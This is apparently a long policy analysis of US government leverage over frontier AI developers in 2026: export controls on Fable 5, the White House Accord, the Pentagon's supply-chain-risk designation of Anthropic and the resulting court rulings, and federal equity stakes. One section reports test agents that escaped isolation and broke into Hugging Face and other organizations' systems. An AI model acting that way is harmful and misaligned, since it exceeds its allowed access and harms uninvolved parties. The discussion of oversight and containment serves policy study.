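Senior technical staff from Anthropic had reached Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks stalled within two days. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer can provide. Fortune (2026) reported that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, then met Lutnick and other officials, while the chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept a low profile to reduce friction.

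On 26 June the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a 30 June letter in which Lutnick told Brown that a licence was "no longer required" for either version. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The controls had lasted 18 days, and for most of that time they also kept Mythos 5 from organizations that used it to defend their own systems.

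The department dropped the requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. It also promised to give designated government partners expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, provide staff and computing power for government research, and warn quickly about serious bypasses.

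The June order let developers decide whether to offer early access. Anthropic was already giving some, but it agreed to give more during a dispute in which the government could keep Anthropic's best models off the market. In July, Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's pathway.

The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the letter was the mandatory preclearance the order had disclaimed. This slightly overstates the case, because the letter stopped a model that was already on sale and did not require any other developer to seek permission in advance. But a developer that heard Kessler's remark would have good reason to consult officials before its next launch. The outcome also left the department free to send another letter. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week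 government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

Anthropic responded by proposing a scale for scoring bypasses, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score would depend on how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass that led to the suspension would score very low on added capability. The scale would not bind the government, but officials who ignored a low score would have to explain why.

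### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI accepted restrictions on a new model without a public fight. On 26 June, two weeks after Fable 5 became unavailable, it began a preview of GPT-5.6 and, at the government's request, limited access to approved customers, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI said such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders and foreign partners.

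Officials can make a request without a statute, and a company that agrees to it has no government decision to appeal. OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a developer that refused. Because officials also restricted Anthropic's main rival, it is less likely that they were acting only out of hostility to Anthropic. But OpenAI could plan its launch around the limits, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product from paying customers within hours.

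### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft did not sign. CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, and makes sure the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor checks them independently. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and oversees the arrangement.

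Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the Accord doesn't name a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor, and audits of different companies would be hard to compare. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it might make sense to make the measures law later. On the same day, the president ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days.

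In early October the president created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as chair. Its three vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The vice president and the defence secretary are members. The Force has 120 days, until about February 2027, to report to the president on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation.

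The White House did not publish the charter when it announced the Force, but the *Wall Street Journal* saw it, and Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* summarizes the newspaper's account. Under the charter, the companies remain the main managers of risk, and the Force recommends ways to strengthen the government's response under powers that agencies already have. The administration can extend the Force's work or transfer it to an agency. The charter also proposes examining whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reported that the Force commissioned a council of scientific advisers at its first meeting, in mid-October, to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

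On 3 December officials and the signatories agreed dates for carrying out the Accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company should have an internal team, have hired an external auditor, and announce how it will monitor its models' behaviour. The White House gave no date for a finished audit. By 31 January 2027 the companies should have minimum internal standards in place. They also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance, so a late meeting would not strictly break the commitment.

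### What is enforceable

Most of these measures depend on the companies' consent.

| Measure | What it asks of developers | Can the government compel it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | Reports on training, weights and safety tests | Yes, until January 2025 |
| CAISI agreements | Access to models for testing | No |
| June 2026 order | Up to 30 days' early access to covered models | No |
| Fable 5 letter | A licence before any foreign national uses the model | Yes, with civil and criminal penalties, until 30 June 2026 |
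| GPT-5.6 preview | A launch limited to approved customers | OpenAI agreed to a request |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Nothing directly; it advises the president | No |

President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it imposes no legal penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies and sets up no certification system, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. A company that broke its promises might still face legal action under older laws. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers, and shareholders can sue a listed company such as Meta if it misleads them about its audits. California's SB 53 constrains developers more firmly, because its reporting duties carry fines and apply to every large developer, whether or not it has signed the Accord.

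### Safety regulation and state control

Anthropic's statement of 12 June says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A safety regulator and a government that controls a company can both order a product off the market. The difference is whether officials publish their criteria, have a clear basis in law, allow a real appeal and treat similar companies alike.

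The Federal Aviation Administration's grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after the aircraft's second fatal crash in five months, is a useful comparison. The agency also acted quickly against one manufacturer's product. But Congress had given it explicit power over aircraft safety, it published the order with its reasons, and the order applied to every American airline that flew the plane. Anyone with a substantial interest could challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

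Published criteria let a developer predict a decision and prepare for it, and let outsiders judge whether officials applied a rule or acted out of dislike. The NSA has some reason to keep its benchmark secret, since developers could train their models to do well or badly on tests they had seen. But it could keep only the test questions secret and publish the kinds of attack that concern it, the level of danger at which a model becomes covered, and the procedure for deciding. The letter to Anthropic contained no standard that another company could have followed.

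A law written specifically for the release of AI models would also define how far officials may go. Congress would have to specify who decides, on what evidence and for how long, whereas officials who adapt an export law have to answer those questions themselves. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to single companies. A Republican, Keith Self, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", though he expected the government to write more rules on frontier models.

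An appeal is useful only if it is fast, because newer models replace frontier models within months. A law could let officials suspend a release immediately but end the suspension after two weeks unless they persuaded a judge with access to classified evidence to extend it. The government could then act in a real emergency without first convincing a judge, but could not use the delay itself as pressure in a negotiation.

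The evidence on equal treatment is mixed. Jassy had warned about all frontier models, and Anthropic found that its competitors' models could produce the same results, yet the letter named only Anthropic's. The government could reply that a failed safeguard matters more on Fable 5 because the underlying model is better at hacking than its rivals. That would justify different treatment if officials had shown that the bypass reached those stronger abilities, but Anthropic says the bypass did not reach them. By these standards, the letter was closer to state control than to regulation, although Anthropic kept its owners, staff and weights throughout.

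### The case for stronger powers

The best evidence that the government needs more power came after Fable 5 had returned. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cyber test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed an incident of its own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

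The organizations whose systems the agents entered had not agreed to take part in an experiment. The developers had strong commercial reasons to avoid such embarrassment, but their precautions still failed. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not realize that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). A developer that slows down to improve its precautions may also lose ground to one that does not, whereas a government can impose the same precautions on all developers. A government may also know of foreign threats that it cannot describe to a company.

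But the agents escaped during tests, so a power to block releases would not have stopped them. Officials would have needed rules on how developers isolate agents, a duty to report escapes promptly, inspectors who can see how companies use models internally, and authority to halt a dangerous test. The Super Intelligence Force is considering a reporting duty, which is the mildest of these measures. Authority to halt tests would involve officials in a developer's daily work much more than the letter of 12 June did. If there were no published criteria or appeal, a developer ordered to halt a test would have even less chance of contesting the order, because the public would not notice that anything had stopped.

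## Military contracts and classified use

The US government also buys frontier AI, and it can pressure suppliers in ways ordinary customers cannot. Its defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. By early 2026 the Pentagon wanted all developers to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic insisted on keeping two restrictions, the Pentagon excluded it from defence work as a security risk.

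### How a model reaches a classified network

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the Pentagon came to use Claude. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting. It also developed Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, which the Pentagon has used since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic delivers each finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. The Pentagon and the cloud companies then test the model's security and give it prompts that resemble real tasks, and the model goes into use only if it passes. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

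Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. Nor can it send out a small correction the way a software company would. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon then tests before deciding whether to install it.

Classified deployment removes most of Anthropic's usual protections against misuse. On the commercial version of Claude, automatic safeguards can detect harmful activity and sometimes interrupt it. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic cannot see. Anthropic's usage policy still applies as a contract, but Anthropic cannot enforce it technically or directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

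A developer cannot see how its model is used on a classified network, so a contractual ban on mass surveillance depends on the Pentagon's own compliance or on an insider reporting a breach. Refusals trained into the weights remain after delivery, so a developer that wanted a restriction to hold on such a network would have to train it in beforehand.

### The Pentagon's agreements

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer, bringing the combined maximum to $800 million. The Pentagon did not promise to spend the full amounts, and it initially committed just under $2 million to OpenAI.

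Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial policy. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Axios reported in February that xAI had accepted that standard for classified systems. On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia to put their technology on classified networks for lawful operations.

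### The dispute over two restrictions

The Pentagon made its demand to Anthropic in autumn 2025, while the two were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then spent three months exchanging emails and draft terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

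Amodei argued that existing surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept limits on these uses.

Michael later said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company for permission if they needed an exception. He called this an "approval role" in military operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. But a commander who needed an exception during an operation would still have had to ask a company for it, which helps explain why the offer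 caused such offence.

In January, Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on the use of AI against a democracy's own citizens, and Hegseth said publicly that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". When they met on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

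Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

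### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks. According to the extracts OpenAI published, the Pentagon may use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, the two sides added a term that bars intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

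OpenAI also planned to run its models only from the cloud, keep its own safety filters and keep security-cleared staff involved. If that works as described, OpenAI would see more of how the Pentagon uses its models than Anthropic does with Claude Gov. OpenAI's clause on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's ban, because the Pentagon writes some of the policies it refers to. Amodei told his employees that the arrangement's safety layer was "safety theater".

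### The designation and the lawsuits

The formal justification for Anthropic's designation came after the announcement. On 2 March Michael finished a four-page memo arguing that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Hegseth signed the designation the next day. Anthropic received it on 4 March, and that morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

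Hegseth relied on two statutes, Section 3252 and Section 4713, that let an agency exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its computer systems. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers. In 2010, Congress passed the law that became Section 3252 out of concern that global supply chains exposed the Pentagon to attack. Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

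| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Main steps required | Consult officials, find in writing that milder measures will not do, and explain this to Congress | Make a similar written finding, and let the supplier respond first unless the matter is urgent |
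| Court's decision on Anthropic | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic had to sue twice, because the 2018 law sends challenges under Section 4713 directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. It filed both cases on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation on 26 March.

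The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. From then on, the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its own work, but the government could not enforce the wider bans.

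### The California ruling

Judge Lin decided the case for Anthropic on three grounds. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) notes that each would have been enough on its own.

The first ground was retaliation for speech, which the First Amendment forbids. The government argued that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and would have done the same if the company had kept quiet. Lin pointed out that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which officials praised Claude and gave the company its clearance. The record contained no concern about a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

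Lin also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government labeled it a security risk and barred it from contracts. This mattered because the main concern in the memo was mistaken, and Anthropic could have explained that it has no access to a model once the Pentagon installs it. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. It argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

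Finally, the designation did not fit Section 3252. Lin read the law as targeting covert acts such as hidden malicious code, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Hegseth had asserted that no milder measure would work, but there was no evidence that anyone had considered one. Pentagon rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

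Lin cited Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage, because the threat implied that Claude was essential to national security. She also cited Michael's email of 4 March and the government's later talks with Anthropic about using Mythos. The email is the most damaging evidence, because Michael was trying to close a deal with a company he had called an unacceptable threat two days earlier. The threat to use the Act is less conclusive. An army can need a supplier it distrusts, although it would make little sense to try to protect soldiers by forcing a suspected saboteur to provide software.

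The government did not defend the legality of Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic. It argued that he could not have meant what he wrote, because he had no power to order it. Lin struck down both the ban and the designation. Anthropic lost its claim that the president's order violated the separation of powers. The ruling also left the Pentagon free to use ordinary procurement procedures to stop buying Claude.

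### The D.C. Circuit ruling

A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and those refusals had more than once stopped government users from getting what they asked for. There had also been a disagreement over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad.

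The case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the law required a bad motive, since the words around "manipulate" concern sabotage and malice. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority disagreed and counted training a model to refuse tasks as manipulating its design and operation. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

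Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that it was enough for the majority that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply a changed version, even if it could not reach into a classified network. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as writing that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage".

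This is a more plausible danger than the one in Michael's original memo, but the evidence that Anthropic would cause it is thin. The refusals documented in the California case happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The disagreement over the military operation began when an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in it. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The Pentagon tests each new model before installing it, and in the California case it offered no evidence that its tests would miss a change, although testing cannot be guaranteed to find every hidden behaviour in a model.

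The D.C. Circuit also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards were sufficient, and that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, which concerned a narrower statute and much broader bans. But the two courts considered much the same events and gave opposite answers about why the Pentagon acted.

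Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that Congress meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". The majority's reading is broad enough that it could cover a drone maker whose software keeps its aircraft away from airports, since that software also limits what the product will do. The agency would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would work, but the supplier has little protection if the court defers to those findings.

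### Where the case stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* quotes Anthropic's argument that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Anthropic also argues that the Pentagon did not give it the required chance to respond. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority had treated procedural shortcomings as harmless because a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance.

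Until the court or the Pentagon changes the designation, contractors cannot use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. They may use it for other customers, and civilian agencies may still buy it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises contractors to check for indirect uses, such as other vendors' products that include Claude, and to expect officials to ask them to certify that they have removed it.

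### How much developers depend on the government

The direct value of Anthropic's and OpenAI's Pentagon agreements is small relative to their revenue. It therefore does not support one argument for expecting soft nationalization, which is that developers will come to depend on government contracts and so do what officials want. Anthropic's agreement averaged at most $100 million a year, or 2.5 percent of the roughly $4 billion in annualized revenue that press reports gave when the company signed it in mid-2025. Reuters, citing a source, reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, which cuts the share to about 0.15 percent. If the Pentagon had spent the whole $200 million of OpenAI's agreement in one year, that would be 0.5 percent of the $40 billion in annualized revenue reported for OpenAI in August.

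Developers have even offered the government their products almost for free. In August 2025, Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1. Such an offer makes sense if the company wants influence or customers who will pay more later, but it does not suggest that the company needs the money now.

The indirect losses could be much larger, because many businesses that buy Claude also work for the government. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of bans could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 and between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients. Even $2 billion would be 20 times the yearly ceiling of its Pentagon agreement, and about 14 percent of the $14 billion in annualized revenue it announced in February.

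That was a forecast by a company seeking an injunction, but more than 100 business customers did contact Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, although the Pentagon does not run that agency.

The government answered that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had suspended the bans by then. But the injunction did not cover the Section 4713 designation, which remained in force while revenue passed $65 billion. A frontier developer can evidently prosper without Pentagon work, but nobody knows whether it could survive if everyone who works for the Pentagon had to stop dealing with it.

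Cloud companies are the most serious case. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude, and Anthropic trains and runs its models on computers it rents from cloud companies. The same three and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Taken literally, Hegseth's post would have forced them to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Within about a week, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all announced that they would keep offering Claude outside defence work. If they had cut Anthropic off, it could have lost much of its computing power within weeks, long before any court ruled.

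Officials also control some of what developers need to grow. The Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced chips, so it can delay a data centre that an American developer wants to build abroad, such as OpenAI's planned site in Abu Dhabi. The department used its export powers to shut down Fable 5 in June. A July 2025 executive order promised faster federal permits for large data centres and opened federal land to them, and officials could favour companies that cooperate. Federal officials have less direct control over electricity, since states and utilities make most decisions about new power plants and grid connections. There is no public evidence that officials used permits or electricity supply against Anthropic.

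The Pentagon also depended on Anthropic. Claude was the first frontier model on its classified networks, and although the president called the company a danger to American troops, he gave the Pentagon six months to stop using its models. By April, news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying Mythos. The stronger a model is, the harder it is for the government to do without it. This gives a leading developer bargaining power, but it also gives officials a stronger reason to take control.

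### Who should decide what is permitted

The government's supporters argue that Americans elect a president to command the armed forces, that Congress and the courts set the limits, and that nobody elected Amodei. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that operational control belongs to the commander in chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier's power to withhold or alter vital technology is an operational risk even if the supplier never intends sabotage. Government control should also appeal to people who share Anthropic's values, because another supplier might use the same power to stop the military from defending an ally that the supplier's owner disliked.

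Anthropic's supporters reply that "lawful" covers a great deal when the law is outdated or doesn't address a use. The government can, for example, legally buy records of where Americans' phones have been. Analysts once lacked the time to turn millions of these records into a picture of each person's life, but an AI model could do it cheaply. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't ban the weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. A supplier's refusal at least forces officials to find another supplier or argue for the use in public.

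Anthropic also had a practical argument, which does not require anyone to prefer its morals to the government's. If a manufacturer knows that its product fails under certain conditions, selling it for use in those conditions would be irresponsible. This argument supports the ban on autonomous weapons while models remain unreliable. It gives less support to the ban on mass surveillance, because surveillance would be more dangerous if the model worked perfectly.

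Both sides exaggerate what a contractual restriction can do on a classified network. A company that cannot see a breach or switch off its model has no veto in practice, although Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. This lack of control also means that the contract gives citizens little protection from officials who are prepared to break it in secret. The contract works best with officials who keep their agreements, and the Pentagon's refusal to sign suggests that it expected to be bound. Refusals trained into the model are a much stronger restriction than a contract, so they are a better safeguard but also give commanders more reason to worry.

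Both sides agreed that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, which could have ended the dispute, and Anthropic offered to help it switch. The government's best reason for going further was that other contractors might use Claude in systems they build for the Pentagon, even if the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic. It could have addressed this by instructing those contractors not to use Claude in those systems. It did not need to order every civilian agency to drop Claude, or to tell the military's suppliers to stop trading with Anthropic altogether.

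## Equity stakes, revenue shares and golden shares

If a government doesn't have enough influence over a company as a customer, it can try to become an owner. Under President Trump, federal agencies have acquired stakes in dozens of companies, with a focus on chips, critical minerals and nuclear energy. Some of these stakes bring in money but give the government almost no say over the company, while others give it only a veto. By early December 2026, the government had announced no stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or Nvidia, although politicians and OpenAI had proposed several.

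### What the government gained and gave up at Intel

The largest stake is in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 Trump called for its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. The heads of Microsoft, Nvidia and Dell defended Tan to the president or his aides, according to TechSpot's *Satya Nadella, Jensen Huang, and Michael Dell all urged Trump to keep*. Tan met Trump on 11 August. Trump said he suggested that Intel give the government a 10 percent stake and that Tan agreed, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

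Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August, a notice to investors, sets out the terms. The government promised Intel $8.87 billion that it had already awarded but not yet paid. About $5.7 billion came from a grant under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories, and the other $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for defence. In return, Intel promised up to 433.3 million new shares, which Bloomberg's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025) puts at 9.9 percent of the company. The average price was $20.47 a share, slightly below the market price that day.

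Intel issued 274.6 million of the shares when the deal closed on 27 August. It put the rest in escrow, to pass to the government at $20 each as the Secure Enclave money arrives. If some of that money never arrives, for whatever reason, the government still gets half of the shares that money would have bought, and Intel cancels the other half. A $1 billion shortfall, for example, would leave 50 million shares in escrow, and the government would get 25 million of them free.

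The government also received warrants to buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 percent within five years. The warrants deter Intel from selling the foundry, and this deterrent has grown as the share price has risen. The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* notes that Bloomberg valued the government's main stake at $36 billion in April 2026, which implies about $83 a share. At that price, the government would gain about $15 billion by using the warrants, at the other shareholders' expense.

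The government has little formal say over anything else. It has no seat on Intel's board and no right to inside information. It must vote for the board's nominees and follow the board's recommendations on all proposals except those that would breach the agreement, seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government, or stop Intel from meeting its obligations under the deal. This strengthens Intel's management, because if a tenth of the votes always go to the board, rebel shareholders need about 56 percent of the rest to win a majority, assuming everyone votes.

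In exchange, the Commerce Department removed several conditions from the original grant, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the closing of the deal. Intel no longer has to reach construction milestones to receive the money, share cash with the government if its projects do unusually well, or follow workforce policies beyond what the law requires. It still cannot spend CHIPS Act money on dividends or share buybacks. The department also kept limits on Intel's expansion in certain foreign countries, on research with certain foreign organizations, and on selling control of the company to buyers of concern.

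The exchange has gone very well financially for the government so far. In June 2026 the Reuters columnist Mike Dolan valued the stake at about $50 billion, and Trump had told *Fortune* in May that he "should have asked for more". But the deal reduced the government's ability to direct Intel. The old grant tied payments to progress on particular factories, whereas the government has now promised to vote its shares with the board, so it cannot use them to insist that Intel build those factories.

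### A veto at US Steel

In 2025, the US government obtained a golden share in US Steel as a condition of letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy the company. The share pays no dividend but lets the government veto certain decisions, including some plant closures. According to the R Street Institute, the administration has already used the share to stop US Steel from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

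A veto can only prevent a change, but blocking the plant's closure worked much like ordering Nippon Steel to keep spending money on it. The company bears the cost, while politicians can take credit for the jobs. A golden share in a frontier developer could let the government veto decisions such as publishing model weights, selling the company to foreigners or moving research abroad. If the share also covered withdrawing models, the government could stop the developer from withdrawing one that the army already uses.

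### A cut of Nvidia's sales to China

The government can also take part of a company's income without owning any of its shares. In December 2025 Trump settled the terms on which Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Attack of the Fanboy's *The Commerce Department approved sales of AI chips to Chinese military firms*, which draws on newspaper reports, explains that the chips first had to pass through the United States for security checks and a 25 percent tariff. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government charges the chips on their way in. (Mint estimates the government's cut at only 15 to 20 percent.)

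This arrangement gives officials a financial reason to approve exports, though it gives the government no vote at Nvidia. The Commerce Department decides whether a sale to China is safe, and the government earns money only if the department approves it. The department authorized the sale of nearly 580,000 Nvidia chips under the policy. If each chip sold for $30,000, an assumed round figure, the government's cut would be about $4.4 billion, or half of what it invested in Intel.

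The government will probably receive much less than that, because Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. The approvals had already attracted criticism. Documents that a House committee released in November show that the department approved chip sales to Chinese firms that the Pentagon lists as having military ties. The department says its reviews found little risk of diversion in each case. The prospect of revenue makes those reviews harder to trust, although nobody has shown that it influenced them.

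### Forty-one companies

The Cato Institute counts 41 companies in which the federal government has acquired stakes during Trump's second term, according to CBS News. The count includes warrants and golden shares, so in some of these companies the government is not an ordinary shareholder. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Cato's estimate in June 2026 was about 20. In February the Center for Strategic and International Studies put the total commitment at about $10 billion, most of it for Intel.

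The other stakes vary widely. The Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare earths producer, along with a warrant. If it converted all the stock and exercised the full warrant, it would own about 15 percent of the company, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US stake in Nvidia, report says*. The Pentagon also agreed to pay $35.6 million for 10 percent of Trilogy Metals, a mineral exploration company. In 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to take roughly 2 percent of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries.

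Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at Cato, objects that the administration built this portfolio without legislation. Earlier governments usually bought stakes in companies during a war or a crisis and with lawmakers' approval, as in the 2008 bank rescue. The administration can answer that Congress had already funded Intel's grants and that Intel agreed to the exchange. This defends the spending better than the shares, because Congress voted to subsidize factories under certain conditions, and officials waived some of them in return for shares that Congress had not voted to buy.

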